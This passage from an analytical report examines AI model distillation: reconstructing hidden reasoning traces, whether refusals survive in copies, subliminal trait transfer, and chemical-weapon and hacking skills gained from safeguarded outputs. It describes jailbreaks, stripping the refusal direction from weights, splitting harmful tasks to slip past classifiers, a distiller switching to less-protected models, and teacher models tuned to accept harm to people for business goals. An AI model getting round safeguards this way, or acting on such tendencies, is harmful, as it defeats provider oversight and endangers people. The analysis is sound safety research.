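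With R1 as the teacher, the researchers could compare the reconstructed traces with R1's actual ones. R1's traces averaged 6,131 tokens, and the reconstructions reached 81% of that length, even though the model that wrote them had learned only from the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models. The table gives the Qwen student's scores in percent. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| What the student learned from (teacher: R1) | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
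|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Traces reconstructed from answers | 66.4 | 29.7 | 26.2 |
| Traces reconstructed from answers and summaries | 71.8 | 36.3 | 30.9 |
| Real traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

These numbers give a rough idea of how much protection hiding provides. On JEEBench, the real traces were worth 19.7 points more than the answers and summaries, and reconstruction recovered this share of the difference:

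$$\frac{36.3-24.0}{43.7-24.0}\approx 62\%$$

The same calculation gives about 96% for MATH500 and 70% for LiveCodeBench. However, this test favoured reconstruction, because the small model that supplied the examples had learned from R1's traces and already reasoned in a similar way. A distiller targeting Claude or GPT can't count on having a model that reasons so similarly to the target.

The paper's best-known result comes from its first version, in March 2026. A Qwen student fine-tuned on traces reconstructed from GPT-5 mini's visible outputs scored 77.6% on MATH500, compared with 56.8% for the same student fine-tuned on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries. Training on answers and summaries can make a student considerably worse, as the table shows for R1. The revised version of the paper gives the student's score before any fine-tuning as 71.2%. If that figure also holds for the earlier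 experiment, only about 6 points of the 21-point gap are improvement over the original student, and the rest is damage from training on answers and summaries.

The revised version uses GPT-5.4 mini as the closed teacher, and the researchers tried both R1 itself and the small distilled model as open-weight helper models to supply the example traces.

| What the student learned from (teacher: GPT-5.4 mini) | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
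|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Small helper's own traces, no closed model | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Reconstructed traces, small helper | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| R1's own traces, no closed model | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| Reconstructed traces, R1 as helper | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |

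The answers and summaries were almost useless on their own. The student's fall from 71.2% to 19.8% probably means that it picked up a bad format, since it is unlikely to have lost that much ability in maths. The results with the small helper are the best evidence that something from the closed model reaches the student. Training the Qwen student on reconstructed traces gave scores 10 points higher on MATH500 and 12 points higher on JEEBench than training it on the helper's own traces, and the extra could only have come from GPT-5.4 mini's visible outputs. But the gains over the original student are only 2 and 3 points.

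With R1 as the helper, the distiller hardly needs the closed model. R1's own traces did as well as the reconstructions for Qwen on JEEBench and clearly better for Llama on both tests. This isn't surprising, because R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini at these problems (91.6% versus 91.4% on MATH500). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect reconstruction to help most when the closed model is much stronger than anything the distiller can download. A company copying a leading model would be in that situation, but the experiment only simulates it with a deliberately weak helper.

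The reconstructed traces didn't improve Qwen's coding. Its LiveCodeBench score stayed at 28.9% with R1 as the helper and fell to 25.6% with the small helper model. The researchers attribute this to a style of reasoning that suits maths better than programming.

More data helped. Qwen reached 67.0% on MATH500 with 5,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini and 80.8% with 15,000. Collecting 10,000 responses cost $173.28.

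### After reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues stopped after SFT. Javaheri and colleagues, who expect a serious distiller to continue with RL, added that stage to a similar comparison. They used a cruder reconstruction method, in which a small Llama model with no special training for the job expanded the summaries into full solutions.

The first experiment used an open teacher, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from the other experiments, so that the real traces were available. The student was Llama-3.2-3B. Scores are in percent.

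| Training so far | Traces | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | none | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| Distillation | real | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 | 19.8 |
| Distillation | reconstructed | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| Distillation, then RL | real | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 | 30.5 |
| Distillation, then RL | reconstructed | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 26.7 |
| Second round of both | real | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 | 32.3 |
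| Second round of both | reconstructed | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |

Before RL, hiding the traces appears to work, since the student trained on reconstructed traces scores lower on all three tests than the one trained on real traces. After RL, the gap closes on the two harder tests, where the students average 21.5% with real traces and 21.8% with reconstructed ones. A student trained with RL alone scores about 16%. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that summaries leak enough information to copy the reasoning.

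That conclusion depends on leaving out GSM8K, the easy test, where reconstructed traces left the student 4 points below what it would have scored with RL alone. Averaged over all three tests, real traces added 6.2 points to RL and reconstructed ones only 2.4. The researchers concentrated on the hard tests because a distiller wants help with problems its own model can't solve, which is a sensible reason. A second round of training on harder questions also repaired the loss on GSM8K. But it reopened a gap of about 2 points between real and reconstructed traces on the hard tests, so the two may not be quite equivalent.

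The useful information came from the summaries rather than from the small Llama model that expanded them, but the student could only use it as worked steps. When Javaheri and colleagues had the Llama model write solutions without the summaries, a student trained on those solutions did no better after RL than one trained with RL alone. Training directly on the summaries, without expanding them, gave no lasting gain either.

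The researchers then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, they also had the real hidden traces, extracted with a technique they had disclosed to the companies. More than 99% of these traces matched the length the provider reported. After RL, students trained on the real traces averaged 29.1% (Claude) and 28.8% (GPT-5 mini), and they report similar results with reconstructed traces. They had no such comparison for Gemini.

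The closed-model test is not decisive. On these questions, Claude's hidden reasoning had a median length of only 175 tokens, about a paragraph, so a summary couldn't leave out very much. R1's traces in the other study were about 35 times as long, and a closed model working on a hard research or security problem presumably also writes far more than a paragraph. The student was also too small to show the benefit of learning from a leading model. It did slightly better with traces from the free Qwen teacher (30.5%) than with the real hidden reasoning of Claude or GPT-5 mini.

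The finding also comes from one student model. When Javaheri and colleagues used Qwen students, the results after RL were the same with real traces, reconstructed traces or no distillation. Two other small models, from the Gemma and Falcon families, performed too poorly before RL to be a useful test.

### What hiding buys

Hiding the reasoning adds little to the cost of copying a model. A few hundred dollars pays for thousands of responses, and Javaheri and colleagues say that expanding summaries is cheap compared with the reinforcement learning that follows. The delay is probably short too, since reconstructing the reasoning adds one automated step to preparing the data.

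The larger effect of hiding the traces is that copying takes more computing power. In the Llama experiment, the student with reconstructed traces started 5 points lower and needed RL to catch up on the hard problems. A distiller who can't run much RL therefore loses more from hidden traces than one who can. This is a problem for the providers, because the companies they accuse of distillation train large models of their own and already have the equipment for RL.

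Hiding the reasoning also doesn't protect it if others can recover it. Researchers have recovered hidden reasoning directly, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing the same. The providers say they have blocked the reported methods.

Hiding the reasoning is most likely to give real protection where the visible output reveals little about how the model reached its answer. A provider could try to extend that protection by making summaries vaguer. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this would have some effect, since removing the summaries altogether lowered the Qwen student's JEEBench score by 6.6 points when R1 was the teacher. But the provider can't make the answers vaguer without spoiling the product. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof and needs every step, just as a distiller does.

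Long tasks with tools are harder to judge. Javaheri and colleagues expect them to leak as well, because the user sees many intermediate results. OpenAI's baseline student had access to this kind of material, and the exact traces still gave an advantage at the largest budget. That is the best sign so far that hiding the reasoning protects something that matters, but the study compares exact traces with raw summaries, the weakest material a distiller could use. OpenAI could test how much of the advantage remains by adding a student trained on reconstructed traces.

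## Do the original model's safeguards pass to the copy?

When someone distils a closed model, its classifiers, account controls and monitoring stay with the provider, so refusals are the main safeguard that could pass to the copy. Published claims about whether they do tend to be brief. The Frontier Model Forum says that models with distilled coding skills have learned "little, if any" of their source's safety training. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) says that distilled models "often lose" the teacher's safety alignment, meaning its training to avoid harmful behavior. "Lose" could mean that the teacher's refusals never reach the student, or that the new training weakens refusals the student already had.

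### What the training text leaves out

A distiller who asks about maths and code will see few refusals, and filtering for correct answers then removes most of those. So refusals can drop out of the data even if nobody decides to remove them. To copy the model's refusals, the distiller has to ask harmful questions on purpose and keep the replies.

A developer can also skip this step when distilling its own model. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, then used it in a round of RL on R1. DeepSeek documents no such safety training for the smaller models it distilled from R1.

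A distiller can also use the teacher to create safeguards that follow different rules from the original developer's. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects.

### The evidence for "often lose"

Hartman and colleagues cite two studies for their claim, but only one tests it. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied Meditron-7B, an open medical model that they queried as if it were closed. They sent it 48,000 harmless medical questions and fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on 25,000 of the answers, at a cost of about $12. They then gave all the models 50 harmful medical prompts, and then 5,000 more that another model had generated. A safety classifier judged the responses.

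| Model | Answered instead of refusing, 50 prompts | Unsafe, 50 prompts | Unsafe, 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 before training | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 after training | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

The student clearly became less safe, and the larger test confirms this, though with a smaller effect. But the teacher is a poor stand-in for Claude or GPT. On the 5,000 prompts, it was no safer than Llama 3 had been before training, so it had little safety that the student could have failed to inherit. The two measures are also hard to reconcile. Meditron refused 43 of the 50 prompts, yet the classifier called 33 of its 50 responses unsafe, so at least 26 responses were counted as both refusals and unsafe.

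It's also doubtful that the student copied the teacher well. Jahan and Sun report strong fidelity, but the trained student scored lower than untrained Llama 3 (0.42 versus 0.50) on BERTScore, which measures how close the answers were in meaning to Meditron's. Another measure rose slightly after training, from 0.32 to 0.35. Neither measure shows whether the medical answers were right.

The bigger gap is that Jahan and Sun didn't train a second student, as a control, on the same questions with answers from textbooks or doctors. Without that control, we can't tell whether learning from a model caused the damage or whether any fine-tuning on medical text would have done so.

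The other cited paper, *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used distillation to put safety reasoning into small models, which is close to the opposite. This worked well, so the paper belongs with the evidence that refusals can be copied.

### Harmless training can weaken the student's own refusals

Researchers knew about the second kind of loss before the current dispute. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can make it refuse less often. One likely reason is that a refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the response. A student trained on thousands of direct, helpful answers becomes more likely to start answering a harmful request, and once it has started, it tends to continue.

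Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, include the control that Jahan and Sun lack. They took three small models that already refused most harmful requests and trained each on databricks-dolly-15k, a standard set of everyday instructions. In one version, the student learned only from the set's reference answers. In the other, half of the loss came from those answers and half from matching the probabilities of a larger, safety-trained model of the same family. The scores are the percentage of harmful requests in two collections, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, that each student complied with.

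| Student | Test | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

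Every student model became less safe, even when its teacher was safety-trained. Distillation reduced safety more than plain fine-tuning did in three of the six comparisons, but by a wide margin only for Llama on HarmBench. It reduced safety slightly less in the other three. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from further training in general, so a developer who used no closed model would see it too.

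These figures are for training in the chat format, in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's. Refusals usually held up better without the markers. The match between the teacher's and student's formats seems to matter, although Budathoki and colleagues conclude from the same results that the student's format is the main cause. Llama complied with 39.8% of HarmBench prompts when both used the chat format and 29.8% when neither did, but only 13.4% when only the student used it and 11.4% when only the teacher did. For Gemma, the large losses appeared only when both used it. The paper doesn't explain why a match would matter.

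A distiller working through an API would presumably use the chat format throughout, which is the worst case in these experiments. But it would have no access to the teacher's probabilities, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to a real campaign.

Training on reasoning traces has a similar effect. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds open training sets for reasoning models, found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on reasoning weakened their existing safety training. It describes a trade-off in which models that reasoned better were less safe.

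### Safety tests of models from the accused companies

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When its testers used a common jailbreak, an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The difference alone does not show that distillation caused it.

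R1's weak refusals don't show that safeguards are lost in copying. DeepSeek gave R1 its own safety training, so the refusals may be weak simply because that training was brief or held up poorly against jailbreaks, or because DeepSeek cared more about other things. A company that had never queried an American model could release a model with equally weak refusals.

The comparison can also confuse a model's own safeguards with those of the service that runs it. If testers run one model from downloaded weights and reach another through its provider's API, the second may be protected by classifiers as well as its own refusals, so part of the gap could come from the service.

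The scores of DeepSeek's distilled models have a similar problem, although they look like a more direct test. In the *OpenThoughts* results, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from R1, gave harmful responses to 30.5% of HarmBench, compared with 14.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These scores don't show whether distillation caused the difference, because DeepSeek started from a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the table has no score for that model before distillation.

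Even the 30.5% figure is uncertain, because *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a harmful rate of 79.75% for the same distilled model on a test also called HarmBench. Researchers use different prompts, settings and judges, so scores from separate papers can't be compared to show a decline.

To show that distillation caused weak refusals in an accused company's model, researchers would need to compare two versions of the model, one trained with the closed model's outputs and one without, with all other training the same. Only the company could produce both versions. Independent researchers could run the same comparison on a smaller open model, which would give much better evidence of distillation's effect on refusals than another ranking of finished products.

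### A developer can put refusals back

Anthropic said that illicit copies are "unlikely to retain" safeguards, but it presented no test of this claim. The claim may well be a fair prediction of what rivals will do, though there is no technical reason that copies must lose the safeguards.

Shi and colleagues taught small student models to refuse harmful requests using little training data. They gave a teacher model about 10,000 harmful requests, each with a written safety policy, and had it reason about whether to comply. They discarded the harmful responses and trained the students on the requests and the reasoning, without the policy. A second, smaller round taught the students to use this reasoning only on requests with a disguised purpose and to refuse openly harmful ones directly. On WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 disguised requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 46.7% to 5.35%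 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and from 32.5% to 3.35% for a Llama model of similar size. Training the Qwen model on refusals without the reasoning lowered its rate only to 18.5%. The Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by less than a point.

The teacher model was a distilled model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version of R1. DeepSeek documented no safety training for its distilled models, but when given a policy, this model could teach others to refuse. The 7-billion-parameter version sometimes gave harmful answers and was a worse teacher.

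The choice of teacher also mattered in other experiments. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that a larger or more capable teacher didn't always produce a safer student. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about half of its general usefulness when it learned safety reasoning from a distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters. *ThinkSafe* (2026) favours letting the student write its own safety examples, because reasoning suffers when the examples come from another model. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* disputes this, and reports that strong outside teachers such as DeepSeek-V3.2 reduced harmful responses far more. Both approaches work with open-weight models, so the developer doesn't need Claude or GPT.

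A student model doesn't necessarily copy its teacher's excessive refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher so that it refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless requests. The student learned the safety behaviour without refusing the harmless requests.

Safety training can also make a student less safe. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tried two methods on newly distilled students. The first, preference training, teaches a model to favour the better of two responses to the same request. It cut one Qwen student's compliance with HarmBench's harmful requests from 21% to 7% and left its accuracy about the same. The second, ordinary fine-tuning on safety data with matched prompts, raised compliance to 60%. A developer who used the second method without testing the result could truthfully claim to have done safety training and still release a more dangerous model.

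### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a teacher's preferences, and even harmful tendencies, can pass to a student through data with no apparent connection to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. This complicates the argument so far, which has assumed that a student learns only what the text visibly contains. According to Tang and Yen's summary, the effect was reliable mainly when teacher and student shared a base model.

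A simplified calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and that a little extra training gives the teacher a trait by changing its weights to $\theta_0+\Delta$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's raw output scores on some input respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's scores on that input then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$ (up to a constant factor). The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

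$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. This is true for any input, including a list of numbers. A student from another family starts with different weights, where the change $\Delta$ has no particular meaning, so the argument doesn't apply.

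That would seem to rule out the effect for distillation attacks, because a Kimi or DeepSeek base model doesn't share Claude's starting weights. Tang and Yen tested whether traits can still pass between model families when the text is ordinary question answering.

Researchers used 22 short scenarios to make two versions of Qwen3-32B, one that leaned towards accepting harm to people to meet a business goal and one that leaned towards avoiding it. On ManagerBench, a test in which a model runs an operation and must choose between its objective and someone's safety, the first version chose safety 24.9% of the time and the second 56.3%. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version answered correctly. The training set contained no harmful requests or refusals.

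The students' choices still differed depending on their teacher. A Qwen2.5 student chose safety 31.0% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 58.7% after the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, an IBM model from a separate family, the figures were 28.1% and 51.5%. But when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral teacher, the effect was weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed.

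Part of the signal was in about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have continued differently. These were mostly ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of the training loss shrank the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random tokens shrank the gaps little or not at all. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the gap in some cases but never removed it. Preference training made the students safer overall, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still chose safety less often than students of the unmodified teacher.

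This could work in either direction for a distillation attack. A student that learns from a careful closed model might become somewhat more careful, even if the distiller has removed every refusal, so a kind of safeguard would pass to the copy. But the experiments are far from showing that Claude's caution ends up in a rival's model, since the researchers deliberately trained their teachers to differ from one another and used students with only about 8 billion parameters.

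The study also provides little evidence about whether students inherit their teachers' refusals. Tang and Yen found no consistent pattern in how often the students complied with plainly harmful requests, and they take this as a sign that the effect is specific to the trait they trained. But the two Qwen teachers complied at almost the same rate (5.5% and 5.0% on HarmBench), so there was hardly any difference to pass on. A better test would use teachers that refuse at very different rates.

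### What distillation adds when refusals can be removed anyway

A copy with excellent refusals might still be unsafe. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier findings that refusal corresponds to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Someone who has the weights can suppress that direction without retraining the model. Further training can also remove refusals, and the experiments above show that they can weaken by accident. For a capable attacker, the refusals in an open-weight model are a small obstacle, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without classifiers.

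This weakens one common argument against distillation. If a company releases a powerful model openly, an attacker can remove its refusals whether the company distilled it from Claude or trained it independently. The danger comes from having the abilities in weights that anyone can download. Distillation adds to that danger if it gives open models abilities they would otherwise have gained later or not at all. Whether it does depends on how far open models trail closed ones and how much of their progress comes from copying. Anthropic makes the related point that the risk "multiplies" once a distilled model is open-sourced.

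If the copy stays closed, its developer can put classifiers and account checks around it, as the original developer did. Whether the copy is then safer or less safe than the original depends on the standards of the copy's developer.

Refusals still matter for the many people who would never tamper with a model. A small company might build a medical chatbot on a distilled model and assume it is as cautious as the model it learned from. Jahan and Sun's student model would have given that company's patients unsafe answers, even though no one had tried to remove its safeguards. The missing refusals would cause this harm directly, and a developer could prevent much of it by testing the student after distillation and adding safety training where it fails.

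## Can answers that safeguards allow still transfer dangerous skills?

Refusals and classifiers keep openly harmful answers out of a distiller's data. But a student model can still learn a skill from harmless answers, and that skill can later be used for harm. For example, a model that learns to find and fix security holes in software has learned much of what an attacker needs. This concern motivated OpenAI's study of hacking skills.

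### Judging requests and judging collections

Classifiers mostly judge one request or conversation at a time. Suppose that a classifier gives each exchange $x$ a harm score $h(x)$ and blocks everything above a limit $\tau$. Every exchange in the distiller's collection $D$ then satisfies

$$h(x)\le\tau\quad\text{for all }x\in D$$

The distiller cares about a different quantity, $G(D)$, which is how much better the student gets at a harmful task after training on the whole collection. A limit on each $h(x)$ doesn't limit $G(D)$. Five thousand answers can each teach a little about laboratory technique, and a student trained on all of them may become fairly good at chemistry.

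Reading the whole collection might not help the provider either, because thousands of harmless chemistry questions look like the work of a university or a drug company, which they usually are. The danger comes from what the distiller later does with the answers on its own computers.

An attacker can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and ask a closed model about some of them. This gives the provider more chances to notice than distillation does, because the attacker needs the closed model again for every new task, whereas a distiller needs it only while collecting data.

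### The chemical weapons experiment

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of transfer on eight tasks about making and handling chemical weapons. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, had previously used these tasks to evaluate its classifiers.

The researchers began with four open-weight models that others had already altered to never refuse. These models would help with a chemical weapon but were not very good at it. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer 5,000 harmless chemistry questions, having removed any about substances that might be useful for weapons. They then fine-tuned each of the four models on the answers.

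They reported how much of the gap each student closed between its score before training and the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its restrictions bypassed. The best student, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, closed 38.8% of the gap on average across the eight tasks, which the paper's abstract rounds to 40%. The smallest, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, closed 24.7%.

Any further training on chemistry might have produced some of this gain, so the researchers trained other copies on the students' own answers or on open chemistry textbooks. These copies improved only slightly or got worse, which suggests that Claude's answers contributed something. However, the textbooks were a weak comparison because they ranged from high school to undergraduate level, and a determined attacker could train on the research literature instead.

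A better teacher made a large difference. When Claude 4 Opus answered the questions, the same Llama student recovered 71.1% of the gap. That gap is still measured to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figure doesn't mean that the student came 71% of the way to Opus. Each successive model that the researchers tried from Anthropic and from OpenAI produced a better student than the one before, so the same starting model became more dangerous as closed models improved.

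The effect of more data was less regular. On some tasks the student kept improving up to 10,000 examples, the largest number tested, while on others it stopped improving at about 500.

### What the score measures

The researchers could not test advice on chemical weapons by following it, so they had to score the text. The existing method counted technical keywords that strong models tend to use, but it detected only 10.5% of the realistic mistakes that the researchers planted in good answers.

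They replaced the keyword count with a comparison in which another AI model checks each stage of an answer against reference answers. This caught 50.9% of the planted mistakes. Human experts on chemical weapons also judged which answer was better in 120 pairs, and the new method agreed with them 88% of the time. The keyword count agreed with them 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 72% achieved by just choosing the longer answer. The 38.8% figure comes from the new method, and the keyword count would have put it at 61.5%.

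Even the better method missed almost half of the mistakes, and Kaunismaa and colleagues say that one small mistake in this field can ruin a whole procedure. A student model could therefore score well and still give advice that doesn't work.

The top of the scale isn't very high either. As a check, the researchers scored published procedures from harmless chemistry that experts had vetted. These got 4.6 out of 8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the same tasks got 2.6, and Llama's got 0.8. If a student recovered 38.8% of that gap, it would reach

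$$0.8+0.388\times(2.6-0.8)\approx 1.5$$

which is much closer to where it started than to the experts. The weapons tasks may differ, but the calculation is a reason not to read "40% of the gap" as 40% of the way to a weapon.

Training also changed the student's knowledge unevenly. On one task, the share of Llama's answers that named a workable overall method rose from 0% to 11%. On another, that share fell from 23% to 0%.

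### How far a skill travels

The researchers also varied the subject of the training data. All the students below are the same Llama model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the answers. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Subject of the training data | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (openly harmful, test substances left out) | 50.9% |
| Harmless practical questions from the closest branch of chemistry | 33.7% ± 3.6 |
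| Other harmless questions from that branch | 28.6% ± 4.9 |
| Biology | 16.9% ± 4.1 |
| A different branch of chemistry | 11.2% ± 3.5 |
| Practical questions from that different branch | 7.4% ± 3.4 |

Restricting the distiller to harmless answers lowered the recovered share from 50.9% to 33.7%, or by about a third. This comparison understates what safeguards achieve, because without them an attacker could use Claude's full ability by asking it about the weapon directly, without training a student model.

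The weaker results from more distant subjects also suggest that the students learned some actual chemistry. Answers in those subjects had much the same length and layout, so the subject would have mattered less if the students had only copied Claude's style, as the imitation models of 2023 mostly did. Biology did better than the different branch of chemistry, which doesn't fit the pattern, but the margins of error are large enough that this could be chance.

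Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the company's own research found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects." Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning affects performance on nearly every task, so a student model that learns the reasoning also improves in areas the distiller never targeted.

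Anthropic published almost nothing that would let an outsider check this. Its report doesn't identify the student model or give the amount of data, the tests or any scores. It also doesn't quantify "little", which matters because if even 1% of a million exchanges concerned biology, that would be 10,000 exchanges, as many as the largest training set in the chemistry experiment.

The two findings may be compatible. The student models in the chemistry experiment learned from ordinary written answers, whereas Anthropic was describing campaigns that extracted reasoning, which might transfer more widely than knowledge of a subject. Anthropic's claim is also easier to believe for hacking than for biology. A collection with almost nothing about hacking can still contain a lot of code, and understanding code well is part of the skill of finding its flaws. Biology depends more on facts, and the earlier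 evidence suggests that student models pick up few new facts by learning to reason. Until Anthropic releases its results, the chemistry experiment is the better guide, and it found that training on distant subjects helps only a little.

### Zhipu and Claude Fable

The same report contains the best evidence that safeguards can hinder distillation. Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software vulnerabilities into hacking challenges and tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable, the most capable Claude model on general sale. Fable has stronger cybersecurity safeguards than earlier models, and these degraded the attempt until Zhipu gave up.

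Zhipu's employees then switched to another US company's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, which they used mostly to grade the other model's answers. Anthropic says the employees chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

This is one company's account of how well its own product worked. Anthropic doesn't publish the evidence or explain how it knows what Zhipu's employees were thinking. Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press when US agencies named it among several Chinese distillers that month, according to the AP report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

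If the account is accurate, the safeguards protected Fable but not necessarily anyone else. A distiller can take its challenges to whichever capable model is least protected. Strict safeguards at one company therefore mainly lead distillers to use another company's model, which hurts them only if that model is a worse teacher.

GLM-5.3 turned out to be strong at hacking anyway. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete attacks on its own. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts against the engine that runs web page code in Google Chrome. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56.

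It's hard to tell how much of this came from distillation. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai credits longer post-training and RL on more varied tasks, starting from the same base model as GLM-5.2. That is consistent with Anthropic's account, since a closed model can supply solutions and grades for this kind of training. But GLM-5.3 solved 4% of a set of exploitation tasks on which Opus 4.6 solved none, so it can't have got that ability just by copying Opus 4.6's answers. The ability could have come from the other company's model, from Z.ai's own RL, or from both.

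Anthropic's account also doesn't show whether Fable's ordinary coding answers would have improved GLM-5.3's hacking, which is the kind of problem this section began with. Zhipu was asking directly for solutions to hacking challenges, the kind of request that cyber safeguards are meant to detect.

### From a test score to an attack

The student models in the chemistry experiment were from 2024 and had at most 72 billion parameters. Newer open models probably start much closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or beyond it, so they would have less to learn from that teacher. They might also make better use of a stronger teacher. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gained more than the 8-billion-parameter version, but two sizes are too few to show a trend. Nobody has published the same experiment with a leading open model as the student and a current closed model as the teacher.

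Even with a model that writes better instructions, someone attempting a chemical attack also needs materials, equipment and the practical skill to notice when something has gone wrong, and the experiment measured none of these.

Turning a model's response into something harmful takes less work in hacking, because an attacker can run an exploit on a test machine and see whether it works. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tries to measure how much extra effort someone would need to do this. It divides 430 tasks based on known vulnerabilities into analysing a flaw, demonstrating that it is real, and building an exploit.

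A model can be good at finding and confirming flaws without being equally good at turning them into working attacks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figures when CNA reported them. A student model that learned only from defensive work might show a similar pattern, in which case its score would depend a lot on which stage the test covers.

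The last stage is getting cheap, though. In another of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. Kumari gives the cost as $20.40. Anthropic ran its tests in isolated environments, so they don't show how the model would perform against a live system whose owners are watching for intruders.

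### Why providers can't refuse everything nearby

Kaunismaa and colleagues see some hope for defenders because the transfer fell quickly as the harmless subjects became less closely related to the dangerous one. A provider might need to block only the most closely related harmless subjects instead of all of science. But drug developers use the most closely related branch of chemistry every day.

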